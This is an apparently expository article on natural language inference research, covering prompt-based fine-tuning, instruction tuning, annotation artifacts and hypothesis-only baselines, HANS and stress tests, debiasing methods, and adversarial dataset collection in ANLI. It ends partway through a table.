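A new output layer on a pretrained model starts with random weights, so the model has to learn from the labelled pairs what each output stands for. Developers can avoid this by turning the task into a fill-in-the-blank question, since the model has already seen the words "yes" and "no" many times in pretraining. For example, they might follow a premise about a late ferry with "Based on this, did a boat depart behind schedule?" and a blank. If the model gives "yes" the highest probability, that counts as entailment. Developers can fine-tune a model in this form just as they would with an output layer.

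Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured the benefit in labelled examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa both ways on training sets that ran from 10 examples up to the full dataset, four times at each size, and drew a curve of accuracy against training-set size for each method. Suppose the version with an output layer needs 900 pairs to reach 75% and the prompted version needs 600. At that accuracy the prompt is worth 300 pairs. Le Scao and Rush averaged this gap over the range of accuracies that both curves reach:

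advantage = 1/(a₂ − a₁) × ∫ [h(a) − p(a)] da, taken from a₁ to a₂

Here h(a) is the number of examples the output-layer version needs to reach accuracy a, p(a) is the number the prompted version needs, and a₁ and a₂ are the ends of the accuracy range the two versions share.

The prompt was worth about 3,500 pairs on MultiNLI, give or take 540, and about 280 on RTE, give or take 30. That is under 1% of MultiNLI's training set and about 11% of RTE's. The larger figure does not mean that the MultiNLI prompt was better, because accuracy curves flatten as the training set grows. When the training set is large, a small difference in accuracy corresponds to thousands of pairs, and RTE's training set is too small to produce a figure that high.

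They then replaced the answer words "yes", "no" and "maybe" with random first names, so that the model could not know in advance what an answer meant. On MultiNLI this made almost no difference. The fill-in-the-blank format kept an advantage of about 3,350 pairs, because the model had enough examples to learn which name went with which label. On RTE, the model with names did slightly worse than one with an ordinary output layer. So the meaning of the answer words matters when there is little data to learn it from. The exact phrasing of the question mattered much less, since results mostly varied less between prompts than between repeated runs of the same prompt.

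### Leaving inference out of the training data

By 2021, researchers were asking whether a model could do inference without any labelled inference pairs. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could do many tasks from a description and a few solved examples, but inference was one of its weaker ones. This is likely because people rarely write a premise followed by a hypothesis and a verdict, so pretraining text contains little that resembles the task.

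Instruction tuning was meant to fix this. Developers take labelled datasets for many tasks, rewrite each example as an instruction with its answer, and fine-tune one model on the whole mixture, hoping it will also learn to follow instructions for tasks outside the mixture. Inference datasets were a good test of this because there were many of them and a developer could leave them all out of the mixture.

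Jason Wei, Maarten Bosma and colleagues at Google did this with FLAN in 2021. They grouped 62 datasets by type of task and, for each type they wanted to test, trained a version of the model without it. The version instruction-tuned without any inference datasets still beat GPT-3 by a wide margin on ANLI and RTE, even when GPT-3 got solved examples and FLAN got none. A few weeks later, Victor Sanh, Albert Webson and colleagues published T0, a much smaller model built on T5. They also kept inference out of the training mixture and used it as a test.

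Neither result means that labelled data had become unnecessary, because both models learned from large amounts of it made for other tasks. Some of those tasks are close to inference. FLAN's mixture included yes-or-no questions about a passage, and deciding whether a passage supports a "yes" is nearly the same as deciding whether it entails a statement.

Once instruction tuning had been shown to help models with tasks left out of training, there was little reason to keep excluding good data. Google's next training mixture, for Flan-T5, covered many more tasks and included the inference datasets. After that, a high MultiNLI score was not evidence that an instruction-tuned model could do an unfamiliar task, unless its developers had said what they trained it on.

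### A handful of examples against hundreds of thousands

Most of the models people prompt today are instruction-tuned. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small ones on MultiNLI with a short, plain prompt and between 0 and 15 solved examples. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the three labels rather than reading the text it produced, so a badly worded answer could not lower a model's score. The table compares each model's best result with those of models fine-tuned on MultiNLI, including a Llama model described below.

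| Model | Labelled MultiNLI pairs used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 1 | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 1 | 68.9% |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 10 | 72.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, prompted | 15 | 80.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompted | 15 | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | up to 5,000 | 87% |
| BERT, larger version, fine-tuned | 392,702 | 86.7% |
| DeBERTa, larger version, fine-tuned | 392,702 | 91.1% |

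The best prompted model scores ten points lower than DeBERTa, a far smaller network. The true gap may be larger, because Dikaios and colleagues chose the number of examples for each model using the same scores they reported.

More examples in the prompt did not reliably help. Gemma's F-measure, averaged over the three labels, was 79.9 with no examples and 80.9 with 15. Llama 3.1 did best with a single example, provided it was an entailment. Phi-4-mini was the exception. It scored 50.8 with no examples, dropped sharply with one to five, and reached 80.6 with 15. Since changing the prompt could shift its score by 30 points, it can't have lacked knowledge of English. Most likely the longer prompts made clear what the task was, or how to answer it.

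Results are similar on ANLI, which is harder. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, prompted six models with examples from the dataset's third round to test whether a fixed amount of prompt space is better filled with a few long examples or many short ones. For five of the six models, one of the two groups of shorter examples worked best. The gains over using no examples were modest, at 2.4 to 6.8 points of F-measure. The top score was 66.8, from the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 with 24 examples. The best setting for each model used anything from 1 to 55 examples, so there is no good rule for how many to include.

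The fine-tuned Llama in the table comes from Je and Raffel's *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks, with training sets of 50 to 5,000 examples, and reported its best accuracy on each task.

| Dataset | No training examples | Best with up to 5,000 | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 64% | 87% | 92% |
| ANLI | 39% | 74% | 92% |
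| RTE | 26% | 88% | 94% |

The RTE figure of 26% is far below chance. Je and Raffel counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected string exactly, so much of the 62-point rise probably came from the model learning how to word its answers.

The MultiNLI row shows most clearly how far the need for labels has fallen. With at most 5,000 pairs, Llama matched the result that the larger BERT reached with 392,702, roughly eighty times as many. BERT reached 77% with 5,000. But Llama 3.1 has about 24 times as many weights as BERT, and its developers pretrained it on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), thousands of times as much text as BERT had. It is also instruction-tuned, so its training may have included inference examples before Je and Raffel gave it any.

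Five thousand labelled pairs fell furthest short on ANLI, where Llama began barely above chance and finished 18 points below the human estimate. Je and Raffel also scored 30 tasks by how early the improvement came between 0 and 5,000 examples, and ANLI ranked second to last. MultiNLI and RTE ranked in the middle or higher, which suggests that the number of labelled pairs a model needs depends at least as much on how people wrote the pairs as on the task.

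## Why can models score well without reading the premise?

The workers who wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI had to invent sentence after sentence to fit given labels. Most people doing that for pay will settle on a few tricks, which leave patterns in the wording. Researchers call these patterns annotation artifacts. They reveal the label without the reasoning that the task should test, so a classifier that sees only the hypotheses can learn them and do much better than chance.

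Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, worked out what the tricks were:

- For a true sentence, workers made the premise vaguer. A dog became an animal, a guitar became an instrument, and exact numbers became "some" or "at least".
- For a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose or a detail, using words such as "because", "tall", "sad" and "favorite".
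- For a false sentence, they negated something ("nobody", "no", "never") or gave the person something incompatible to do. Sleeping was popular, since it rules out almost anything else a person in a photo might be doing.

One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock, the possible one is that she is selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the false one is that she is not taking money for them.

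The instructions probably encouraged this. For the two dogs in a field, SNLI's example answers were animals outdoors for entailment, dogs running to catch a stick for neutral, and dogs on a couch for contradiction. "Outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most strongly tied to entailment in SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, found "couch" 477 times in a sample of 133,629 SNLI training pairs, and 81% of those uses were in contradictions.

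### Hypothesis-only scores

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies text by its words and two-word sequences, on hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI's matched set.

Two other papers independently found the same thing that year. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a bidirectional LSTM on the hypotheses of ten inference datasets. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used Naive Bayes, a very simple text classifier. For each label, it multiplies the label's share of the training data by the frequency of each hypothesis word under that label, then picks the label with the largest product. The table adds a later result from BERT.

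| Hypothesis-only model | SNLI | MultiNLI matched |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Naive Bayes (Tsuchiya) | 63.3% | |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Bidirectional LSTM (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| BERT (Proebsting and Poliak) | 72% | |

In 2015, Bowman and colleagues' plain recurrent network scored 72.2% on SNLI using both sentences. BERT did about as well with half the input.

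Tsuchiya ran the same Naive Bayes test on SICK and got 56.7%, exactly what always answering "neutral" would score. SICK's sentences also come from captions and are about as long as SNLI's, so Tsuchiya suspected that the results differed because rules produced SICK's sentences, while people wrote SNLI's hypotheses for a given label. Poliak and colleagues saw roughly the same pattern. Their model beat always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, and its largest gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two in which workers made up a hypothesis for a given label.

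SICK does share some cues with SNLI, though. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and ran it on SICK. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random example of a label above a random example without that label. The model got 0.625, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A classifier with only 4,500 training pairs, most of them neutral, may have been unable to pick up these cues.

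### How strongly does a word point to a label?

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

If a word is equally common under all labels, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. The fraction equals the label's share among uses of the word divided by its share overall. In Poliak and colleagues' counts, "sleeping" occurs 108 times in SNLI hypotheses, 88% of them in contradictions. A third of all SNLI pairs are contradictions, so the fraction is 0.88 / (1/3), or about 2.6, and the PMI, its base-2 logarithm, is 1.4. "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in contradictions, which gives a fraction of 3 and a PMI of 1.6.

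This formula gives rare words scores that are too high, because a word that occurs only once always appears under a single label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each word's count under every label. "Sleeping" then has 195 contradictions out of 408 uses and a PMI of 0.52, while "nobody" has 152 out of 352 and a PMI of 0.37. "Sleeping" ranks higher, which makes sense because a model can use it twice as often.

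Phrases can be even stronger clues to the label. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) looked for word patterns, with gaps allowed, that nearly always came with one label. SNLI hypotheses containing "in this picture" are labeled entailment 96% of the time, and those containing "tall human" are labeled neutral 99.7% of the time. Each phrase occurs in at least 500 training pairs. Few people would naturally write "tall human", so a handful of workers using a template probably wrote most of the hypotheses that contain it.

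The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI tend to be short, since dropping words from a true sentence usually leaves it true. Neutral ones are longer, with a median of nine words, because workers had to add information. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral.

### Easy and hard pairs

To measure how much NLI models rely on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. They called the pairs that fastText labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone "easy" and the rest "hard". The hard part of SNLI's test set became known as SNLI-Hard. They then trained three strong models on full pairs, the newest of which was DIIN (Densely Interactive Inference Network).

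| Model | SNLI, all | Easy | Hard | MultiNLI matched, all | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

About 67 of every 100 SNLI test pairs are easy and 33 are hard. ESIM gets about 5 of the easy pairs wrong (7.4%) and about 9.5 of the hard ones (28.7%), so the hard third of the test set accounts for about two thirds of its errors. On MultiNLI, the hard 46% of pairs account for 72% of its errors.

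ESIM must be getting a lot from the premise, because it scored 71% on the hard pairs. These are the pairs that fastText got wrong, so a model that relied on fastText's cues alone would score zero on them. The 71% understates ESIM's ability, because the cues mislead on many hard pairs and pairs with a mistaken gold label are probably more common there. Its accuracy without help from cues most likely lies between 71% and 86%.

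Tsuchiya tested reliance on cues more directly by training two LSTMs on full pairs and then replacing every word of the test premises with a marker for an unknown word. The accuracy of the network that encodes the sentences separately dropped from 76.8% to 54.1%, which is 20 points above always guessing the most common label. With the premises masked, it scored 66.0% on the pairs that Naive Bayes had classified correctly and 33.7%, about chance, on the others. So a network trained on both sentences had learned to guess from the hypothesis alone, though not as well as a model trained only on hypotheses.

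Pretraining narrowed the gap between SNLI and SNLI-Hard scores but did not close it. In tests by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, ESIM scored 87.6% on SNLI and 75.2% on SNLI-Hard. BERT scored 90.5% and 80.3%, and RoBERTa 91.7% and 82.7%.

### Cues that need both sentences

A hypothesis-only model can't find every shortcut, because some involve the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Guessing "entailment" whenever a hypothesis uses only the premise's words is therefore correct about 96% of the time.

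McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether models had learned such rules. They targeted three:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails anything made from its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
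- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical tree. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

For each rule, HANS has five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. Each template generates 1,000 pairs, for 30,000 in all. The nouns and verbs go together in any order, so a model can't use plausibility to guess who paid whom. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gets 50%.

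The four models trained on MultiNLI included SPINN, a network that combines words by following a grammatical tree. All four did almost perfectly where the rules work, scoring at least 93% in every category. The table shows their scores where the rules fail.

| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap misleads | Subsequence misleads | Constituent misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
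| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT got 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, like the 2005 pair in which Latvia and Turkey change places. Other work had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mainly blamed the training data. In MultiNLI's training set, the overlap rule gives the right label for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261. A model that always answered "entailment" on these pairs would be right 89% of the time, more often than BERT was on the whole test set. Half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care", so a model could learn a second shortcut for those and keep using the overlap rule for the rest.

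HANS is hard for crowd workers too. The researchers discarded more than half of them for failing simple control questions, and the rest averaged 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the remaining workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). If they had followed the overlap rule, they would have done well on entailments and badly on non-entailments, as the models did.

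Retraining on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same templates brought BERT and ESIM close to 100% accuracy, but it's unclear how much they learned beyond the templates. When McCoy and colleagues left passive sentences whose entailment holds out of the extra training data, but kept those whose entailment fails, BERT got 0% on the kind it hadn't seen. It had apparently learned that passives mean non-entailment. On a separate test that compares cats and dogs in short or long sentences, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailments from 28% to 73% for the short ones, but only from 26% to 33% for the long ones.

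### Swapped words and stress tests

Overlap also helps explain the results on the test in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, where the hypothesis is the premise with one word changed. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, compared with 70.5% for the WordNet-based baseline, probably because it predicted "entailment" when the two sentences looked nearly identical.

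ESIM was more likely to answer "contradiction" correctly if the swapped pair of words had appeared in contradictions in its training data. It got 40.2% right when the pair had never appeared in one, 70.6% when it had appeared one to four times, and 98.5% when it had appeared 100 or more times. People scored an estimated 94.1% on the new test, compared with 87.7% on SNLI. Because 87% of the new sentence pairs are contradictions, a program that always gave that answer would beat every model in the study, including the two that used WordNet. The overall score therefore mostly measures how readily a model answers "contradiction" for two similar sentences.

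In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) first examined a sample of errors made by the best single model from the RepEval competition. Word overlap was the most common identifiable cause, behind 29% of them. They then automatically generated tests for each common weakness. The table gives the model's accuracy on the tests made from MultiNLI's matched development set, and on a test of numerical reasoning made from algebra problems.

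| Test | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.2% |
| Antonyms | The hypothesis copies a sentence but replaces one word with its opposite | 15.1% |
| Numbers | The hypothesis changes a number or adds "more than" or "less than" | 21.2% |
| Word overlap | The hypothesis ends with "and true is true" | 47.2% |
| Negation | The hypothesis ends with "and false is not true" | 39.5% |
| Length | The premise ends with "and true is true" five times | 48.2% |
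| Spelling | One word of the hypothesis has a typing error | 51.1% |

Adding a tautology such as "true is true" can't change the correct label, so the drops in those rows are model failures. Annotators matched the original label on 91% of the word-overlap pairs and 85% of the length pairs they checked. The antonym test has noisier labels, since at least two of three annotators chose contradiction for only 86% of a sample, but that is far too little noise to explain a score of 15%.

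In the negation test, the model's extra errors were wrong "neutral" answers, as in the word-overlap test. This is odd, because if the word "not" had triggered the contradiction cue, the model should have wrongly answered "contradiction" more often. Naik and colleagues concluded that adding words that weren't in the premise had hurt the model more than adding a negation. So even when a word is associated with a label in the training data, a model may not use it as a cue for that label.

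The attempted fix had a similar result to the one for HANS. An LSTM trained on pairs ending in "and false is not true" scored 68.9% on the negation test, but only 49.0% when the ending was changed to "green is not red".

In a newer version of the experiment, *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) added one meaningless slang expression, such as "deadass" or "tbh", to the end of each SNLI hypothesis. The accuracy of ELECTRA-small, a pretrained transformer with 14 million weights, fell from 89.1% to 80.2%, and here the errors did move towards contradiction. The larger version of RoBERTa fell by 3.4 points and a prompted GPT-4o-mini by 1.6, so the problem shrinks with size and with wider pretraining. Training on a mixture of clean and informal pairs brought ELECTRA back to 89.4% when it was tested on the same kinds of slang it had trained on.

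### Taking the cues out

If cues in the training data cause these failures, the obvious remedy is to delete the pairs that contain them. The best-known method is AFLite, which Ronan Le Bras, Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues published in 2020. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using a pretrained model's vectors as input, and checks how often they label each held-out pair correctly. It then removes the pairs that are easiest to predict and repeats the process. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62% after this filtering. The filtered data is a harder test, but the drop in accuracy is little evidence of whether training on that data produces a better model.

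Liu, Zheng and colleagues used their own word patterns to filter SNLI's training data. Removing every pair with a pattern that appears with one label more than 80% of the time left about two thirds of the data. Training ESIM on this data raised its accuracy on their own set of hard pairs from 68.2% to 70.9% but lowered its overall accuracy from 87.6% to 86.2%. With a stricter threshold of 50%, only 4% of the pairs remained, and accuracy on the hard pairs dropped to 53.8%.

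Gururangan and colleagues warned that filtering out easy pairs causes two problems. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, so it becomes a cue that a pair is not a contradiction. Filtering also removes pairs that teach useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal.

Zhang and colleagues kept all the pairs and weighted each one by 1 / P(y|h), where P(y|h) is a hypothesis-only model's estimate of the probability of the gold label *y* given the hypothesis *h*. Suppose 100 pairs have "nobody" in the hypothesis, and 95 are contradictions, 3 neutral and 2 entailments. Each contradiction gets a weight of 1/0.95, each neutral pair 1/0.03 and each entailment 1/0.02, so each label has a total weight of 100 and "nobody" no longer predicts the label.

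The weighting makes two entailments count as much as 95 contradictions, so a wrong label on one of those entailments has almost fifty times the weight of a wrong label on a contradiction. To limit this effect, Zhang and colleagues added a smoothing term that limits the weights. With light smoothing, DIIN's accuracy on SNLI fell from 87.0% to 78.9%, while its accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 73.8% to 75.4%. With heavier smoothing, it lost 3.4 points overall and gained 2.2 on the hard pairs. On MultiNLI, the weighting didn't improve accuracy on the hard pairs.

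Another approach is to train against a biased model. In a product of experts, which Christopher Clark and colleagues applied to language datasets in 2019, a hypothesis-only model is trained first and then frozen. During training, its probability for each label is multiplied by the main model's:

p(y) ∝ b(y | hypothesis) × m(y | premise, hypothesis)

Here *b* is the biased model, *m* is the main one, and ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody", *b* gives contradiction 0.9 and the other labels 0.05 each, and *m* gives each label 1/3. If the gold label is contradiction, its rescaled product is 0.9, so the error is small and *m* learns little. If the gold label is entailment, its rescaled product is 0.05, so the error is large and *m* has to use the premise to reduce it. For testing, developers use *m* alone.

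*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that the method barely lowered accuracy on SNLI, from 89.30% to 89.10%, or about 20 test pairs, while agreement with the biased model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. There are good reasons to doubt that this result means much.

The method isn't really a product of experts, because Mathew gives a low weight to any pair on which the biased model is confident, whether its prediction is right or wrong. In the "nobody" example, the contradiction and the entailment would get the same low weight, although the entailment is the pair that could teach the model not to rely on the word. The agreement figure is also hard to interpret. A perfect model would agree with the biased one as often as the biased one is right, and Mathew gives the biased model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in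 another. Both are well below the 63% to 72% that other researchers got from hypotheses alone, so this biased model probably missed many of the cues.

### Hypotheses written by language models

Using a language model to write examples costs less than hiring crowd workers, who can get bored with the task. In 2022, Alisa Liu, Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues used GPT-3 to help make WANLI, a set of about 108,000 pairs. They picked MultiNLI examples that a trained model found ambiguous, prompted GPT-3 to write new pairs with the same pattern of reasoning, filtered the output automatically, and had people label and revise the rest. A model trained on WANLI did better on eight outside test sets than one trained on MultiNLI, which is four times as large, with a gain of 11 points on HANS.

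Language models given the original SNLI instructions write hypotheses whose labels are much easier to predict without the premise than those of hypotheses written by crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak gave several models those instructions and a third of SNLI's training premises, then trained BERT on the resulting hypotheses alone. They also checked 300 pairs from each source by hand.

| Who wrote the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only BERT | Labels the researchers agreed with |
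|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's labels were as good as the workers', but its hypotheses had by far the strongest cues to the label. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. For a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, it wrote that people are outdoors as the entailment and that two women are swimming in a pool as the contradiction. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on the workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, 16 points higher than on the workers' own, so GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain many of the same cues, more consistently.

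This doesn't show that WANLI has the same fault, since its makers gave GPT-3 difficult examples to imitate and people revised the results. But it suggests that the cues come largely from the SNLI procedure, in which a writer gets a premise and has to write one sentence for each label. Replacing the writer doesn't help if the task stays the same. For ANLI, Nie and colleagues changed the task by asking workers to write hypotheses that a trained model would get wrong.

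### Is a cue always an error?

Negation is a real clue to contradiction. Photo captions nearly always describe somebody, so a hypothesis that begins with "nobody" is usually false, and a person without the premise would be right to guess that. Gururangan and colleagues accept that such cues don't make any single example incorrect, and say the problem is the mix of examples. Poliak and colleagues also say that giveaway words are unsurprising and don't invalidate a dataset.

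Two of Poliak and colleagues' other datasets show how different cues can be. In one, each hypothesis attributes a property, such as being sentient, to somebody or something. Their hypothesis-only model got 86.6%, more than the best published system that used premises. It did this partly with world knowledge that a good reader would also use, such as that Mr. Falls is sentient and a campaign isn't. In the other dataset, a program made the hypotheses by replacing words in the premise, sometimes with results like "That is the road the system works". The model seems to have learned that ungrammatical sentences are usually not entailed, which is true only of that program's output.

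A model can reasonably use a cue as a first guess if it changes its answer when the premise shows that the guess is wrong. For example, "nobody" usually signals contradiction, but the premise "The beach is deserted" entails the hypothesis "Nobody is swimming". HANS and the stress tests matter because they include examples where the cue and the premise point to different labels, and the models of 2018 and 2019 mostly followed the cue. An ordinary test set can't reveal this, because its cues agree with the gold label as often as they did in training.

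How well a model can guess the label from the hypothesis alone also depends on the text. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found that a hypothesis containing "Nobody" is a contradiction 99.7% of the time in SNLI but only 77% of the time in MultiNLI, whose premises aren't all about people in photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested MultiNLI's cues on JOCI, a dataset with machine-generated hypotheses that people rated for likelihood, and found that they did slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.46. Using weights to remove the cues lowered the DIIN model's accuracy on MultiNLI's own matched pairs by 4 to 17 points, depending on the smoothing, but raised its accuracy on JOCI from 41% to as much as 49%.

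## Does writing examples against a model make a better dataset?

Nie and colleagues had ANLI's workers write examples to fool a trained model, which made the shortcuts SNLI's writers had used much less effective. A contradiction containing "nobody" or "sleeping" would rarely fool a model trained on SNLI, because the model has already learned to associate those words with contradiction.

### How a pair got into ANLI

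A worker on Mechanical Turk received a passage and a target label and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. The worker then saw the probability that the model gave to each label. If the model's answer differed from the target, the worker explained why the model might have gone wrong, and the task ended. Otherwise the worker tried again with the same passage and label, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.

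The model could also disagree with a writer because the writer was wrong, so two other workers labelled each disputed pair. If both chose the writer's label, the pair counted as a confirmed model error. If only one did, a third worker broke the tie. When the checkers agreed on a different label, it replaced the writer's, and when nobody agreed, Nie and colleagues discarded the pair. Writers earned a bonus for each confirmed error.

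Over the whole project, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of hypotheses. Other people confirmed the writer's label for about half of these, or 9.5% of all hypotheses. This check removed the rest, which were mistakes by the writer or pairs without a clear answer.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new pairs and the existing datasets, and workers tried to fool that model in the next round. The development and test sets contain only confirmed model errors. Some test pairs come from workers whose pairs never appear in the training data, so a model can't do better on them by learning those workers' writing habits.

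ANLI's training set is much less selective because it also includes every failed attempt to beat the model, where the model labelled the hypothesis correctly. These pairs make up at least four fifths of the 162,865 in the training set, and nobody checked their labels.

### Three rounds

In the first round, workers wrote examples against the larger version of BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In the second and third rounds, they wrote against several copies of the larger version of RoBERTa that differed only in the random seed used in training. The program picked a copy at random for each attempt so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single one.

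| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Opponent's training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | The same, FEVER (fact-checking) and round 1 | The same and round 2 |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to articles, RTE-5 texts |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
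| Confirmed model errors, share of hypotheses | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Tries per model error, mean | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Time per confirmed error, mean | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

The share of confirmed errors fell by more than half between the first and second rounds. The unfamiliar genres explain its slight rise in the third, since it fell again on Wikipedia passages, to 6.9%.

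Nie and colleagues treat this rate as a measure of how good the model is, provided that the writers and passages stay about the same. By this measure the models improved, but the drop after round 1 isn't all due to adversarial training data. RoBERTa replaced BERT at the same time and would have been harder to fool even without that data. The limit on tries also doubled, which probably added failed attempts on the most difficult passages.

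### What a score of zero means

The BERT model used as the opponent in round 1 of ANLI gets 0.0% on that round's test set, compared with 33% for guessing. That score doesn't measure how good the model is, because the test set contains only pairs it had already got wrong. The same model scored 86.7% on MultiNLI's matched development set, and in round 1 it agreed with the writer on about 70% of hypotheses, even though the writers were trying to make it fail.

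The score does show that people with no special training could find a thousand such pairs. Other models' scores on the same pairs are more informative. RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets, got 47.6%, so a better model correctly labeled about half of the pairs that BERT got wrong.

In the later rounds the opponent could score above zero, because one copy of the model might get a pair right that another got wrong. But RoBERTa with the same training data as the opponent got only 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3, well below chance. Nie and colleagues concluded that the writers had found weaknesses common to RoBERTa models.

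The next table shows the scores after training on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI. XLNet is another pretrained transformer, but annotators did not write ANLI examples against it. The MultiNLI scores are for the matched development set.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
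| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 60.2% |

RoBERTa beats BERT by 5 points on MultiNLI. It leads by 16 points on round 1 of ANLI, which workers wrote against BERT, but by less than one point on rounds 2 and 3, which they wrote against RoBERTa. XLNet is behind RoBERTa on MultiNLI but ahead of it on rounds 2 and 3. So the gap between two models on ANLI depends heavily on which one the workers wrote against, even after the models are trained on all the new data.

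### New cues for old

Hypothesis-only models perform poorly on ANLI, as Nie and colleagues report, but in rounds 2 and 3 RoBERTa does little better when it also sees the passage. With the passage, it gets only 26 more pairs right out of 1,000 in round 2 and 19 more out of 1,200 in round 3.

Either the test pairs are extremely hard or the training pairs are poor. To check the training pairs, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone, and it scored 86.3% on MultiNLI. That matches the score of BERT trained on the 943,000 pairs of SNLI and MultiNLI, though RoBERTa trained on those pairs gets 90.8%. They concluded that the tests are so hard that the best models can't do better than guessing from the hypothesis alone.

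A model that sees only the hypothesis can still beat chance on ANLI. When trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, it gets 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three rounds, so the cues from those datasets don't work on ANLI. Adding FEVER and ANLI to its training data raises these scores to between 43% and 50%, so the new writers had habits of their own. The model they wrote against had trained only on earlier data, so it couldn't exploit habits they picked up during a round. Only the next round's model, after training on those examples, could do that.

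### Is an adversarial pair worth more?

Nie and colleagues tested whether ANLI's pairs are more useful for training than ordinary ones by comparing training sets of equal size. They trained RoBERTa once on all of SNLI and MultiNLI, and once on a set in which ANLI replaced 162,865 of those pairs, about a sixth of the total. The scores are from the development sets.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI matched |
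|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 48.0% | 24.8% | 31.1% | 93.2% | 90.8% |
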